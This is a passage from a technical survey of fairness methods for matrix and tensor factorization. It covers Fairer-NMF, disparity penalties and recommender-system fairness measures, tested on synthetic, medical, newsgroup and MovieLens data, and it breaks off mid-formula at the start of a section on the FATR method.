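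The objective does not fully determine the solution, because a group that is not the worst off could have needlessly bad factors $W_g$ without changing the maximum. Kassab and colleagues therefore also require each $W_g$ to minimize its group's own error given $H$. Some groups may then have a smaller excess than the worst-off group, but this does not increase any other group's error.

### Estimating a group's own error

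For PCA, a single calculation gives a group's own best error exactly, but for NMF that error has to be estimated. The algorithm runs ordinary NMF on the group's rows several times from different random starts and takes the average error as $B_g$. The experiments use five runs.

The measured excess error can therefore be negative. Any shared model is also a valid model of each group's rows, so its error on a group cannot be lower than the group's true minimum, but it can be lower than an average over runs that stopped at mediocre solutions. Kassab and colleagues do not regard this as a problem, since a negative value arises only when including the other groups has not made the group's reconstruction worse than the benchmark. They also see a merit in the average, because it reflects how difficult the group's data are for the algorithm as well as how complex they are.

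That merit is debatable. If the solver does badly on one group's data, $B_g$ is set too high and the min-max objective gives the group less priority because of the solver's failure. Using the lowest error from the runs instead of the average would bring $B_g$ closer to the group's true best error without extra computation.

### Alternating minimization

The first of the two algorithms alternates between $H$ and $W$. With $W$ held fixed, it finds the best shared topics by solving

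$$\min_{H\ge 0,\;t}\;t\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|X_g-W_gH\|\le t\,\|X_g\|+B_g\ \text{ for every } g.$$

Each constraint requires the length of a vector that depends linearly on $H$ to be at most a linear function of $t$. Such a problem is a second-order cone program, which is convex, so standard solvers can find its global minimum.

The algorithm then holds the new $H$ fixed and finds $W$ by non-negative least squares. This step minimizes the total error, and because no two groups share rows of $W$, it also minimizes each group's error.

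The first step minimizes the largest excess error over $H$, and the second never increases any group's error. The largest excess error therefore never rises from one step to the next, and its sequence of values converges. This guarantee covers only the values, and the algorithm may still stop at a local optimum, so the result can depend on the starting point.

### Multiplicative updates with slowly changing weights

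The second algorithm avoids the cone program by keeping a count $c_g$ for each group. Every round has four steps:

1. Find the group with the largest excess error and add 1 to its count.
2. Multiply each group's rows of $X$ and $W$ by $c_g/\|X_g\|$.
3. Apply one ordinary multiplicative update to $H$, using these rescaled tables.
4. Apply one ordinary multiplicative update to $W$, using the original data.

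A group that is often the worst off accumulates weight, and the shared topics move towards it. After 100 rounds, one more count changes a group's share of the total by less than one percentage point, so the weights settle. Kassab and colleagues also tried giving all the weight to whichever group was currently worst off. On their synthetic data, the worst-off group kept changing and the method did not converge to a good solution.

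The update for $H$ also takes a shortcut. The exact step would minimize a weighted sum of the groups' relative errors, but the algorithm works on a weighted sum of their squares, which is easier. With $k$ groups, fully minimizing the sum of squares would give a weighted sum of errors at most $\sqrt{k}$ times its minimum, or about 1.4 times for two groups. Because of the shortcuts, there is no guarantee that the largest excess error never rises.

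The steps as printed also have a flaw. All counts start at zero, so only one group has any weight in the first round. If that group has no data in some column, the update multiplies that column of $H$ by zero, and later rounds cannot restore it. In a table where two groups have data in entirely different columns, the other group would keep a relative error of 100% at every rank. The reported results are much better, so the code presumably keeps the entries slightly above zero or sets the first weights differently. Starting every count at 1 would solve the problem.

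### Synthetic groups

The first test uses the table in which ordinary NMF favours a three-pattern group over a six-pattern group of the same size. Under Fairer-NMF, the two groups had similar errors from rank 6 upwards. At lower ranks the six-pattern group still had the larger error, which the objective permits because that group would also have a large error if factorized alone. Alternating minimization gave the groups comparable excess errors, while multiplicative updates equalised them less well.

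The table is simple enough to solve by hand. At rank 6, the ordinary fit has a relative error of 71% for the six-pattern group and 0 for the other. The min-max solution gives four factors to the six-pattern group and two to the other. It retains two thirds of each group's sum of squares, so both groups have a relative error of 58%.

The trade-off is much less attractive at rank 3. The ordinary fit uses all three factors for the three-pattern group and leaves the six-pattern group with an error of 100%. Fitted on its own, the six-pattern group would have an error of 71%, so its excess is 29 percentage points. The min-max solution shifts the factors slightly towards this group, until both groups have an excess of 27 points. The six-pattern group's error falls from 100% to 98%, while the three-pattern group's rises from 0 to 27%. A min-max rule allows any loss to the better-served group in return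 for a gain to the worse-off one, as long as the better-served group doesn't become the worse-off one.

Kassab and colleagues call this example extreme by design and use it to warn that their method can increase the error for some groups. They say an analyst may prefer to treat groups with almost nothing in common as separate populations. Samadi and colleagues ruled out that option on legal and ethical grounds.

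The second table has three groups, two of them built from the same patterns. Fairer-NMF brought the errors of all three groups close together at every rank from 1 to 6. Multiplicative updates again produced results that varied more between random starts, and at the higher ranks they did not consistently give the first and third groups the same error.

### Heart patients and a probable labelling error

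The Cleveland heart disease data contain 13 attributes, such as age, resting blood pressure and cholesterol, for 303 patients. Kassab and colleagues removed sex and diagnosis from the data, then compared the reconstruction errors for women and men. They counted 201 women and 96 men, and concluded that ordinary NMF favoured the women.

The labels are almost certainly reversed. The original record of the data, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988), codes men as 1 and women as 0. The counts add up to 297, the number of patients without missing values in KEEL's *Heart Disease (Cleveland) data set*, so the two groups appear to be the complete records split by sex. In Hugging Face's copy of the file, *Heart*, 14 of the first 19 patients are men. If women made up two thirds of the file and the rows were in no particular order, the first 19 would include that many men less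 than once in 2,000 times.

With the labels corrected, men are the larger group, and ordinary NMF favoured them. This also fits the usual effect of group size. The correction assumes that the plots and the counts contain the same mistake. If only the counts in the text were wrong, ordinary NMF would have favoured the smaller group, which is possible but less likely.

The errors are easier to follow by group size than by sex. With separate models of ranks 1 to 5, the group of 96 had a slightly lower error than the group of 201. Under the shared ordinary model, the two errors were about equal at those ranks, so sharing a model had raised the smaller group's error more. Fairer-NMF made the excess errors similar and brought each group's error close to its value under a separate model. At rank 10, the excess was consistently negative for both groups. Only 12 columns remain once sex is removed,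 so a rank-10 model compresses the data very little and has enough factors to fit both groups with little trade-off.

At ranks 1 to 5, ordinary NMF already gave the groups nearly equal errors, and Fairer-NMF produced a small gap because one group is easier to compress. Kassab and colleagues point out that, at these ranks, Fairer-NMF reconstructs some patients' data less accurately than ordinary NMF does. They warn that the result might no longer seem fairer if a hospital used the factors to predict heart disease. They did not train such a predictor, so the size of any effect on diagnosis is unknown.

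### Newsgroup documents

The largest test uses 1,500 documents from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups. The six groups are topics rather than groups of people: computers (389 documents), recreation (316), science (315), politics (209), religion (193) and items for sale (78). The entries of the table are word frequencies, adjusted so that words found in many documents count for less.

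When each subject was modeled separately with 20 topics, the relative errors ranged from about 70% to 85%, and the "Sale" group had the lowest. When all six subjects shared 20 topics, their errors were all close to 90%, and "Sale" had the highest. With Fairer-NMF, "Sale" again had the lowest error, the other subjects followed in the same order as under separate models, and all six had very similar excess errors.

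As in fair PCA, the benchmark for a small group is probably too low, which would account for part of this reversal. Twenty topics for 78 documents is about one for every four, compared with one for every 19 in the computer group. Computing the benchmark on other messages about items for sale would show how much of the excess is real, but the experiments measure errors only on the documents used for fitting.

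Excess error also rose with the rank, or number of topics, although every group's error fell, because separate models improved faster than the shared one. The excess must eventually fall back to zero, since with enough topics both kinds of model fit the data exactly. It is also zero with no topics, when both are equally bad. An analyst who chose the number of topics by minimizing excess error could therefore end up with a model that describes every group badly.

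The two algorithms performed equally well on the newsgroup and heart data, but alternating minimization was much slower. A single fit could easily take more than an hour on the newsgroups. The longest run of multiplicative updates on either data set, at any rank, took 129 seconds on the same 12-core processor. An hour is therefore enough for at least 27 runs of multiplicative updates from different random starts, which would reduce the method's main weakness. Kassab and colleagues recommend multiplicative updates in most cases and alternating minimization for small data sets or critical applications.

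### Penalising disparity instead

An earlier approach compares each group with the other groups instead of with its own best fit. In *Towards Fair Unsupervised Learning*, Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov (2022) work with generalized low-rank models, which include PCA, NMF and the clustering method k-means. These models minimize a loss on the entries of the table plus penalties on the factors. An infinite penalty on negative entries gives NMF. This penalty rules out exactly the same factors as the hard constraint in Kassab and colleagues' method, although they contrast the two. The main difference between the methods is how they measure fairness.

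Let $z_g$ be the average loss in group $g$, and let $w_g$ be weights that sum to 1, usually the groups' shares of the data. One objective in this framework adds a disparity penalty to the average,

$$\sum_g w_g z_g+\lambda\sum_g d(z_g,\bar z),\qquad \bar z=\sum_g w_g z_g,$$

where $d$ is a distance. With a large $\lambda$, this can reward levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. For two groups of equal weight and the absolute difference as the distance, the penalty equals $\lambda|z_1-z_2|$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds one half, raising the smaller error lowers the objective.

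Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov mainly use a different function, the weighted log-sum-exponential:

$$T=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\sum_g w_g e^{\alpha z_g}=\bar z+\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\sum_g w_g e^{\alpha(z_g-\bar z)}.$$

The second form shows that $T$ is also an average plus a disparity penalty, since the last term is zero when all groups have the same loss and positive otherwise. But $T$ never falls when a group's loss rises, so it does not reward levelling down. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, $T$ becomes the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ grows, it approaches the largest group loss. During fitting, it in effect weights each group in proportion to $w_g e^{\alpha z_g}$, so groups with larger errors count for more.

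In the 100-person table, this function gives compromises that are missed with the penalty of Xu and colleagues. With the loss measured per person, the ordinary line remains best up to an $\alpha$ of about 0.2, and the best line then turns gradually as $\alpha$ increases. At $\alpha=1$, the error is 0.64 for the majority and 1.45 for the minority. Both errors approach 0.8 for very large $\alpha$.

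Neither version subtracts a group's own best error, so both can conflict with a rule based on excess error. On the newsgroups, the ordinary errors were all near 90%, so a disparity penalty would have little to correct. But "Sale" had a large excess error, and Fairer-NMF widened the gaps between the subjects' errors to remove it. A rule based on equal errors suits a setting where people need equally accurate descriptions, regardless of why some groups are harder to describe. Excess error better measures what a group gives up by sharing a model. Kassab and colleagues call for a direct comparison of the two approaches but do not run one.

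Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov tested their framework on a census data set and two sets of credit records, using 15 values of $\alpha$. On the data used for fitting, a larger $\alpha$ reduced the disparity between groups and raised the average loss. When they held back 30% of the rows, this pattern did not always hold on those rows for k-means, and the fully min-max solution was sometimes no longer the fairest. They recommend choosing an intermediate $\alpha$ by testing on held-out data. Their finding concerns clustering and raw losses, but Fairer-NMF needs the same check because its experiments do not establish whether equal excess errors would carry over to new patients or documents.

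The framework can also penalise differences in the groups' average predicted values instead of in their errors. This targets the score gap, which can be large even when every group's errors are small.

### When the groups are unknown

Fairer-NMF needs a group label for every row. Kassab and colleagues outline two ways to work without labels, but do not test either. The first forms groups from the data by clustering the rows or splitting people by their topic values in $W$. This would find people who share a strong topic, but a neglected group may have no topic of its own. Its members would then have low values on every topic, like anyone else whose data the model describes poorly.

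The second is to run ordinary NMF, group the rows by the size of their reconstruction errors, and apply Fairer-NMF to those groups, repeating if necessary. As with PCA, sorting by error can produce groups out of pure noise. The benchmark $B_g$ gives some protection against this when groups are large. If a large group has high errors only because its data are noisy, a separate model will also fit it badly, so its excess error will be small. The excess will be large if the group's members share a pattern that the main model missed, because a separate model will fit them well. This protection fails for small groups because a separate model can fit their noise.

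If every person is a separate group, every benchmark is zero and the method minimizes the largest relative error of any individual. One unusual or wrongly recorded row could then determine the topics for everyone.

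## Penalties on rating gaps and error gaps in recommenders

Fair PCA and Fairer-NMF compare how well a shared model rebuilds each group's training data. A recommender's predictions for unrated items can be unfair in ways that reconstruction error doesn't measure. They may be lower for women than for men when sex shouldn't matter, or they may consistently understate how much women like certain items. A common remedy is to add a penalty to the matrix factorization loss. Early penalties targeted the gap between the groups' average predictions, while later ones compare the groups' prediction errors.

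### Recommendation independence

Toshihiro Kamishima and his colleagues published the first of these penalties in 2012. The survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) found no earlier research that met its criteria.

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues were originally concerned with the "filter bubble", the narrowing of what people see when a system learns their habits. *Efficiency Improvement of Neutrality-Enhanced Recommendation* (2013) describes a Facebook user who befriended more progressives than conservatives, until conservatives began to disappear from his friend suggestions. No recommendation can be neutral in every respect, because recommending means treating some features as relevant. They therefore let the user choose one feature that should not influence the recommendations, such as political conviction, gender or a film's release year.

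The formal condition is demographic parity between the predicted rating and the chosen feature. *Recommendation Independence* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2018) calls this condition "recommendation independence" and gives the example of job matching, where an applicant's sex or race should not affect the result.

Their model adds average levels for users and items to the usual product of factors, and keeps a separate set of parameters for each value $z$ of the sensitive attribute:

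$$\hat r_{ui}^{(z)}=\mu^{(z)}+b_u^{(z)}+c_i^{(z)}+p_u^{(z)\top}q_i^{(z)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall level, $b_u$ is user $u$'s tendency to rate high or low, and $c_i$ is the same for item $i$. The fit minimizes

$$\sum_{(u,i)\in K}\left(r_{ui}-\hat r_{ui}^{(z)}\right)^2+\eta\,D(\hat r,z)+\lambda\,\mathrm{reg},$$

where $D$ measures how strongly the predictions depend on the attribute, $\eta$ sets the weight of that penalty, and the last term is the usual penalty on large parameters. (The 2013 paper defines its added term so that larger values mean more independence, then adds it to a quantity to be minimized. Taken literally, that would reward dependence, so the sign must be a slip.)

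Each user in these data has only one recorded gender, so women's ratings train one set of parameters and men's ratings train the other. Only $D$ links the two sets. This comes close to fitting a separate model to each group, which Samadi and colleagues ruled out for PCA.

The simplest penalty matches means. If $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the average predictions for the two groups,

$$D_{\text{mean}}=(m_0-m_1)^2 .$$

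A penalty on the gap between two groups' mean predicted ratings is quick to compute, and later work on tensor recommenders used a penalty of this kind as a baseline. But it can be zero even when the groups' predictions differ greatly. Suppose half of the women's predictions are 2.5 and half are 3.5, while half of the men's are 1.5 and half are 4.5. Both groups average 3, so the penalty is zero. Yet the user's sex can be inferred from any single prediction, and a site that recommends anything with a predicted rating of 4 or more would make recommendations only to men.

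The 2018 methods also compare variances. According to *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, both methods approximate each group's predictions by a normal distribution. One of them penalises the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. For two normal distributions it is

$$D_B=\frac{(m_0-m_1)^2}{4(\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2)}+\frac12\ln\frac{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}{2\sigma_0\sigma_1},$$

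where $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are the groups' variances.

The other penalises the mutual information between prediction and group,

$$I(\hat R;Z)=\sum_z \Pr(z)\int \Pr(r\mid z)\,\ln\frac{\Pr(r\mid z)}{\Pr(r)}\,dr .$$

Mutual information measures how much a prediction reveals about the user's group, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. The first versions estimated it from a histogram or from one normal distribution per group. Neither gave a convenient formula for the gradient, and the optimization did not finish within several days on 100,000 ratings, while penalties with simple gradients took minutes. If the pooled predictions are also treated as normal, with variance $\sigma^2$, the mutual information reduces to $\tfrac12\ln\sigma^2-\tfrac12\sum_z\Pr(z)\ln\sigma_z^2$, where $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance of predictions in group $z$. This is almost as easy to compute as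 the group means.

In the example above, with equal numbers of women and men, both measures equal 0.26, so either would detect the difference in spread. The exact mutual information is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, because each person's gender can be determined from the predictions. The normal approximation captures only differences in mean and variance.

Even when predicted ratings are exactly independent of sex, recommendations can still follow stereotypes. Suppose a job site predicts a rating of 5 for nursing and 1 for engineering for every woman, and the reverse for every man. Half of each group's predictions are 5 and half are 1, so the predicted rating is independent of sex, but sex alone determines which jobs people see. A penalty computed separately for each job would detect this, but one computed over all predictions together cannot.

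### The cost in accuracy

Kamishima and colleagues tested the penalties on 9,409 ratings by 200 users of 300 films. The ratings use a five-point scale and come from MovieLens, a public dataset. They used two attributes, the user's gender and whether the film appeared after 1990. Older films tend to get higher ratings, perhaps because mostly the good ones are still watched. With almost no penalty, the average predicted rating differed by 0.36 between old and new films but by only 0.024 between women and men.

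Ordinary factorization had a mean absolute error of 0.759, compared with 0.903 for predicting the average rating, 3.74, for every user and item. The factors therefore reduced the error by only 0.144 of a point, and any loss of accuracy should be judged against that amount. As the weight $\eta$ rose from 0.01 to 100, no penalty increased the error by much. On the full set of 100,000 ratings, mean matching made predictions less dependent on release year without a noticeable loss of accuracy. It had little effect on the gender gap, which was already very small.

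Closing the gap between the groups' average predictions should raise the error only slightly in these tests. Suppose an ordinary model is right on average for each of two groups, the groups' average predictions differ by $d$, and one group supplies a share $w$ of the ratings. Shifting each group's predictions by a constant so that both averages equal the overall average raises the mean squared error by $w(1-w)d^2$, which is at most $d^2/4$. The increase is at most 0.032 for release year and 0.00014 for gender, compared with a mean squared error of around 0.9 for factorization on MovieLens. These tests therefore give little idea of how much the error would rise if the groups' ratings differed by a point or more.

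The same calculation suggests correcting after the fit, without a penalty. Kamishima and Akaho do this in *Independence Enhanced Recommender System by a Post-Process Approach*, training a standard model first and then enforcing independence.

The 2013 study also tried a stricter penalty, rating matching, which compares the two predictions the model would make for the same user and film under each value of the attribute:

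$$\sum_{(u,i)\in K}\left(\hat r_{ui}^{(0)}-\hat r_{ui}^{(1)}\right)^2 .$$

It reduced the dependence on gender but not the dependence on release year, the opposite of the pattern for mean matching. Kamishima and colleagues suspect that the restriction was too strong for release year. Another possible explanation is that the model has spare parameters, because each film has only one release year and its ratings therefore determine only one of its two levels $c_i^{(0)}$ and $c_i^{(1)}$. Fitting can set the other level so that the two predictions agree, which satisfies much of the penalty without changing the average prediction for old or new films.

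### When preferences differ between groups

*Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017) argues that demographic parity is appropriate only when preferences are unrelated to the sensitive attribute, but tastes vary with gender, race and age. If women like a musical more than men do, predicting the same rating for both groups underestimates how much women will like it and overestimates how much men will, so both groups get worse recommendations.

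Their alternative adapts an idea that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed for yes-or-no decisions. That idea requires equal error rates among people with the same true outcome, rather than equal decisions across groups. A model may then predict different ratings for women and men, as long as it is equally accurate for both.

Penalizing error gaps works only if the observed ratings are a fair standard. Yao and Huang assume that users rate items according to their true preferences, but acknowledge that this can fail because a student's rating of a course also depends on whether the classroom was welcoming. If women gave a computing course low ratings because their classmates were hostile, an accurate model would predict low ratings for other women too, and comparing errors would reveal no unfairness. Requiring predicted ratings to be independent of gender would raise those predictions,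 but it would not improve the course and might send more women into the same classroom.

Kamishima's tutorial slides for the Japanese imaging symposium SSII (2023) also present demographic parity as a remedy for biased data, and equal error rates as a remedy for the model's errors when the observed outcomes are already fair. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) links methods that enforce equal outcomes to the worldview "we're all equal", which attributes observed differences between groups to bias rather than to merit or taste.

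Independence can also be the right goal for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of the ratings. *Model-Based Approaches for Independence-Enhanced Recommendation* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2016) mentions complying with laws and regulations, excluding information that a user does not want considered, and treating content providers fairly. For example, the law may forbid an employer to consider sex, even if it predicts applicants' preferences well. For fairness to providers, the attribute belongs to the items, and a shop might want its predicted ratings to be independent of the brand.

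### Four ways to compare errors

Yao and Huang define four measures that compare a disadvantaged group with an advantaged one, women and men in their main example. For item $i$, let $e_{W,i}$ be the average predicted rating minus the average true rating among women, and let $e_{M,i}$ be the same for men. Each measure takes a difference between the groups on each item and averages it over all $n$ items. Yao and Huang compare these measures with non-parity, the difference between the two groups' average predicted ratings over all predictions, which ignores the true ratings.

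Suppose there is one item, women's true average is 4, men's is 3, and the model predicts 3.5 for both. Then $e_W=-0.5$ and $e_M=0.5$.

| Measure | Formula | This item |
|---|---|---|
| Non-parity | $\lvert \bar y_W-\bar y_M\rvert$ | 0 |
| Value unfairness | $\frac1n\sum_i\lvert e_{W,i}-e_{M,i}\rvert$ | 1 |
| Absolute unfairness | $\frac1n\sum_i\big\lvert\,\lvert e_{W,i}\rvert-\lvert e_{M,i}\rvert\,\big\rvert$ | 0 |
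| Underestimation unfairness | $\frac1n\sum_i\lvert\max(0,-e_{W,i})-\max(0,-e_{M,i})\rvert$ | 0.5 |
| Overestimation unfairness | $\frac1n\sum_i\lvert\max(0,e_{W,i})-\max(0,e_{M,i})\rvert$ | 0.5 |

Here $\bar y_W$ and $\bar y_M$ are the average predictions for women and men. Non-parity is 0 for this item, although the predictions are too low for women and too high for men. Predicting the true averages of 4 and 3 would reduce value unfairness to 0 but raise non-parity to 1. No prediction can make both zero here, because for any single item the score gap plus the value unfairness is at least the true difference in preference.

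Underestimation unfairness is useful when a missed recommendation does the most harm, for example when a strong student never hears about a subject that would suit her. Overestimation unfairness is useful when people must spend time examining each recommendation.

The formula for absolute unfairness does not match Yao and Huang's description of it. They write that it will be high if women's predictions are off by 2 points in either direction while men's are within 1 point, but the formula averages each group's signed errors before taking absolute values. If two women have errors of +2 and −2 on the same item, their average error is 0. If two men both have an error of +1, absolute unfairness is 1, and the men appear to be the worse-served group. If the men's errors are +1 and −1, absolute unfairness is 0. Taking absolute values first, as an absolute error gap in tensor completion does, would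 give an average error of 2 for women and 1 for men in both cases.

Value unfairness always equals the sum of underestimation and overestimation unfairness. If women's average error on an item is higher than men's, the model overestimates women at least as much as men and underestimates them at most as much. The differences in overestimation and underestimation therefore add up to the whole gap between $e_W$ and $e_M$. A penalty on value unfairness thus penalizes both kinds of unfairness.

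All four measures compare the groups only with each other, so levelling down, or making predictions worse for the better-served group, can reduce them. If a model underestimates women's ratings by half a point and predicts men's correctly, lowering its predictions for men by half a point brings all four measures to zero. Only the ordinary error term in the objective discourages this.

The full objective is the factorization loss plus one of the five measures as a penalty. Squaring the outer difference when it is below 1 smooths the penalty. The loss and the penalty have equal weight in the experiments, although a user could weight them differently.

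### Simulated course ratings

Yao and Huang distinguish two causes of unfair predictions. Population imbalance means some types of user are more common than others. Observation bias means some types of user are more likely to rate certain items, often because earlier recommendations steered them there. To separate the two, they simulated 400 students and 300 courses. Each student is a woman or a man who either enjoys science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) or does not. The courses appeal mostly to women, are in STEM, or appeal mostly to men.

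The table gives the probabilities that a student likes and rates a course, in that order of course types.

| Students | Share if imbalanced | Chance of liking | Chance of rating if biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not STEM | 40% | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Women, STEM | 10% | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Men, STEM | 40% | 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 |
| Men, not STEM | 10% | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.5, 0.35 |

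A rating is +1 for a course the student likes and −1 otherwise. In the balanced population each type makes up a quarter of the students, and with unbiased observation every rating has a 40% chance of being recorded. Combining the two populations with the two observation patterns gives four sampling schemes.

Women are half of the students in every scheme, so the simulation does not test what happens to a small minority. Population imbalance here means that fewer women than men like STEM. On average, a woman has a 32% chance of liking a STEM course and a man has a 68% chance, compared with 50% for both in the balanced population. Demographic parity is questionable when true preferences differ by sex, as they do in the imbalanced population.

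With ordinary factorization, averaged over five runs, prediction error and the four error-based measures were all lowest under uniform sampling, higher under biased observation, higher still with an imbalanced population, and highest with both together. Non-parity rose sharply under biased observation but seemed unaffected by population imbalance. Yao and Huang note that the recorded ratings differ between groups when observation is biased, so high non-parity need not indicate an unfair model.

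They then tested the penalties under the most unequal scheme, with two latent factors. They measured error and unfairness by comparing the predictions with the true expected ratings of student–course pairs not used to fit the model.

| Penalty | Squared error | Value | Absolute | Under | Over | Non-parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.443 | 0.107 | 0.544 | 0.362 |
| Value | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.177 | 0.063 | 0.199 | 0.324 |
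| Absolute | 0.205 | 0.535 | 0.267 | 0.135 | 0.400 | 0.294 |
| Underestimation | 0.269 | 0.512 | 0.401 | 0.060 | 0.456 | 0.357 |
| Overestimation | 0.130 | 0.296 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.228 | 0.321 |
| Non-parity | 0.324 | 0.697 | 0.453 | 0.124 | 0.573 | 0.251 |

Each penalty reduced its own measure, by between 31% for non-parity and 62% for value unfairness. The value penalty worked best overall. It reduced overestimation unfairness more than the overestimation penalty did, and absolute unfairness more than the absolute penalty did. Penalising absolute unfairness raised underestimation unfairness from 0.107 to 0.135. The non-parity penalty narrowed the score gap but slightly raised every other measure and the prediction error, as one would expect from the objection to demographic parity.

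Surprisingly, four of the five penalties also made the predictions more accurate, and the value penalty cut the squared error by more than half. Fairness constraints normally reduce accuracy on the data used for fitting, though they can improve predictions on other data by preventing overfitting. But the ordinary model was very poor to begin with. Every true expected rating is either 0.6 or −0.6, so predicting 0 for everything gives a squared error of 0.36. Ordinary factorization reached only 0.317, although two factors are enough to represent the true preferences exactly. The model used a fixed regularization weight and stopped training after 250 iterations. With better settings, it might have reduced both the error and the unfairness without any penalty, so the table probably overstates what the penalties contribute.

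The exact settings are also uncertain. In the main paper's table of rating probabilities, men who don't enjoy STEM rate STEM courses more often than men who do. *New Fairness Metrics for Recommendation that Embrace Differences* (Yao and Huang, 2017), a workshop version of the same work, swaps the two men's rows, which makes more sense, and gives 500 iterations instead of 250. The two papers' results are identical to the last digit, so at least one description must be wrong.

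The workshop version also reports that a combined penalty on underestimation and overestimation brought every measure except non-parity close to its minimum. The main paper suggests that this penalty may suit practitioners. Underestimation and overestimation unfairness add up to value unfairness, so the combined penalty is the same as the value penalty except for the smoothing.

Adding a penalty should roughly double the training time, because the penalty takes about as long to compute as the ordinary error. But on the simulated data, the value penalty raised the time from 13.46 to 43.71 seconds, partly because of inefficiencies in the code.

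### Film ratings

The test on real data uses the larger MovieLens collection, with ratings from 1 to 5 by 6,040 users. Yao and Huang kept films in five genres with a visible gender difference, and users who had rated at least 50 of those films. This left 2,953 users and 1,006 films. Men rated more science fiction than women did (50 films per user compared with 31), while women rated more romance (55 compared with 37).

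The ratings themselves differ much less. Women's average rating was 0.21 points higher than men's for musicals and 0.09 higher for romance. For action, science fiction and crime, the two averages were within 0.03 of each other. The data are therefore a good test of observation bias but a weak test of whether parity does harm when men's and women's preferences differ.

| Penalty | Squared error | Value | Absolute | Under | Over | Non-parity |
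|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.234 | 0.126 | 0.107 | 0.153 | 0.036 |
| Value | 0.886 | 0.223 | 0.128 | 0.102 | 0.148 | 0.041 |
| Absolute | 0.887 | 0.235 | 0.124 | 0.110 | 0.151 | 0.023 |
| Underestimation | 0.888 | 0.233 | 0.128 | 0.102 | 0.156 | 0.058 |
| Overestimation | 0.885 | 0.234 | 0.125 | 0.112 | 0.148 | 0.015 |
| Non-parity | 0.887 | 0.236 | 0.126 | 0.110 | 0.152 | 0.010 |

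In the paper's experiments, each penalty gave the best score on its own measure without significantly changing prediction error, but most of the improvements were tiny. The value and underestimation penalties each reduced their own measures by about 5%, the overestimation penalty by 3% and the absolute penalty by 2%. Only the non-parity penalty had a large effect, cutting the score gap by 72%. Accuracy barely changed because the predictions barely changed, apart from the score gap.

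The smoothing helps explain the weak effects. When the groups' average errors on a film differ by 0.2 points, the squared penalty for that film is only 0.04. With equal weights, the ordinary squared error of about 0.9 dominates the fit. Yao and Huang did not report results for heavier weights, so it is unclear how much a stronger penalty could reduce the unfairness or what drawbacks it would have.

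The figures also do not fit the formulas exactly. Underestimation and overestimation unfairness should add up to value unfairness, but without a penalty they add up to 0.260, while the reported value unfairness is 0.234. Rounding cannot explain the difference, so the code must have departed from the printed definitions somewhere.

### A second run on the films

Farnadi, Kouki and colleagues (2018), in *A Fairness-aware Hybrid Recommender System*, reran the same models on MovieLens as baselines for their own method. They followed the same filtering steps but ended up with 2,965 users and 1,305 films. They divided the 443,079 ratings into five parts and tested on each part in turn. The table gives results for three of the six factorization models and for two versions of their own system. It reports the root mean squared error, the square root of the error in the earlier tables.

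| Model | Root mean squared error | Value | Absolute | Non-parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization | 0.944 | 0.395 | 0.282 | 0.084 |
| With non-parity penalty | 0.945 | 0.396 | 0.281 | 0.083 |
| With value penalty | 0.948 | 0.390 | 0.279 | 0.131 |
| Rule-based system | 0.922 | 0.354 | 0.261 | 0.224 |
| Rule-based system with fairness rules | 0.908 | 0.358 | 0.251 | 0.159 |

Each penalty improved the measure it targeted by only about 1%, even less than in the original test. The non-parity penalty lost nearly all its effect, and the value penalty raised non-parity by more than 50%.

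Sampling noise may account for much of the value unfairness in both tests. The five-part split leaves an average of 68 test ratings per film. If 17 of these come from women and 51 from men, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.94, the groups' average errors on a film will differ by about 0.21 by chance. Films with fewer ratings will show larger differences, and the measure weights all films equally. A model with no systematic bias could therefore have a value unfairness well above 0.2, and no penalty used during fitting can remove noise in the test ratings. The simulated data do not have this problem because predictions are compared with the true expected ratings. Yao and Huang warn that reductions in unfairness do not always carry over to new ratings when the data are sparse.

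An analyst can check for this by randomly relabelling users as women and men many times and recomputing the measure each time. The measure would be evidence of unfairness only to the extent that it is higher with the real labels than with the random ones. Neither study reports such a check.

The system of Farnadi and colleagues predicts ratings from weighted rules, such as the rule that similar users give similar ratings to the same film. Its fairness rules push women's and men's average ratings towards equality for each film and each genre. This is a form of demographic parity computed item by item, so it would also act on the stereotyped job predictions that an overall penalty misses. Adding the fairness rules reduced prediction error from 0.922 to 0.908 and non-parity from 0.224 to 0.159. Value unfairness rose slightly, from 0.354 to 0.358, so the system's advantage over factorization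 on that measure comes from its other rules.

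## Removing a sensitive attribute from tensor factors

Penalties on rating and error gaps act on a recommender's predictions, but its factors can still encode the group. *Fairness-Aware Tensor-Based Recommendation* (Zhu, Hu and Caverlee, 2018) introduces FATR, a method that changes the factors themselves. FATR gives the sensitive attribute its own columns in a factor matrix, pushes group information out of the other columns, and deletes the attribute's columns before making recommendations. It aims for demographic parity, so the objection that parity ignores real differences in preference applies here too.

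Zhu and colleagues' main example is recommending experts on Twitter. According to their slides, an account counts as an expert on a topic once another user adds it to a Twitter List named after that topic. The data form a tensor of experts, users and topics, with a 1 wherever a user has shown interest in an expert on a topic. Experts are the sensitive mode and race is the sensitive attribute, so fairness here concerns the people the system recommends.

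### Label columns and the overlap penalty

Let $r$ be the rank. The matrix $A$ holds $r-2$ ordinary factors for each expert, and $S$ holds two fixed label columns. $S_{i1}$ is 1 if expert $i$ is white and 0 otherwise, and $S_{i2}$ is the reverse. The model for expert $i$, user $j$ and topic $k$ is

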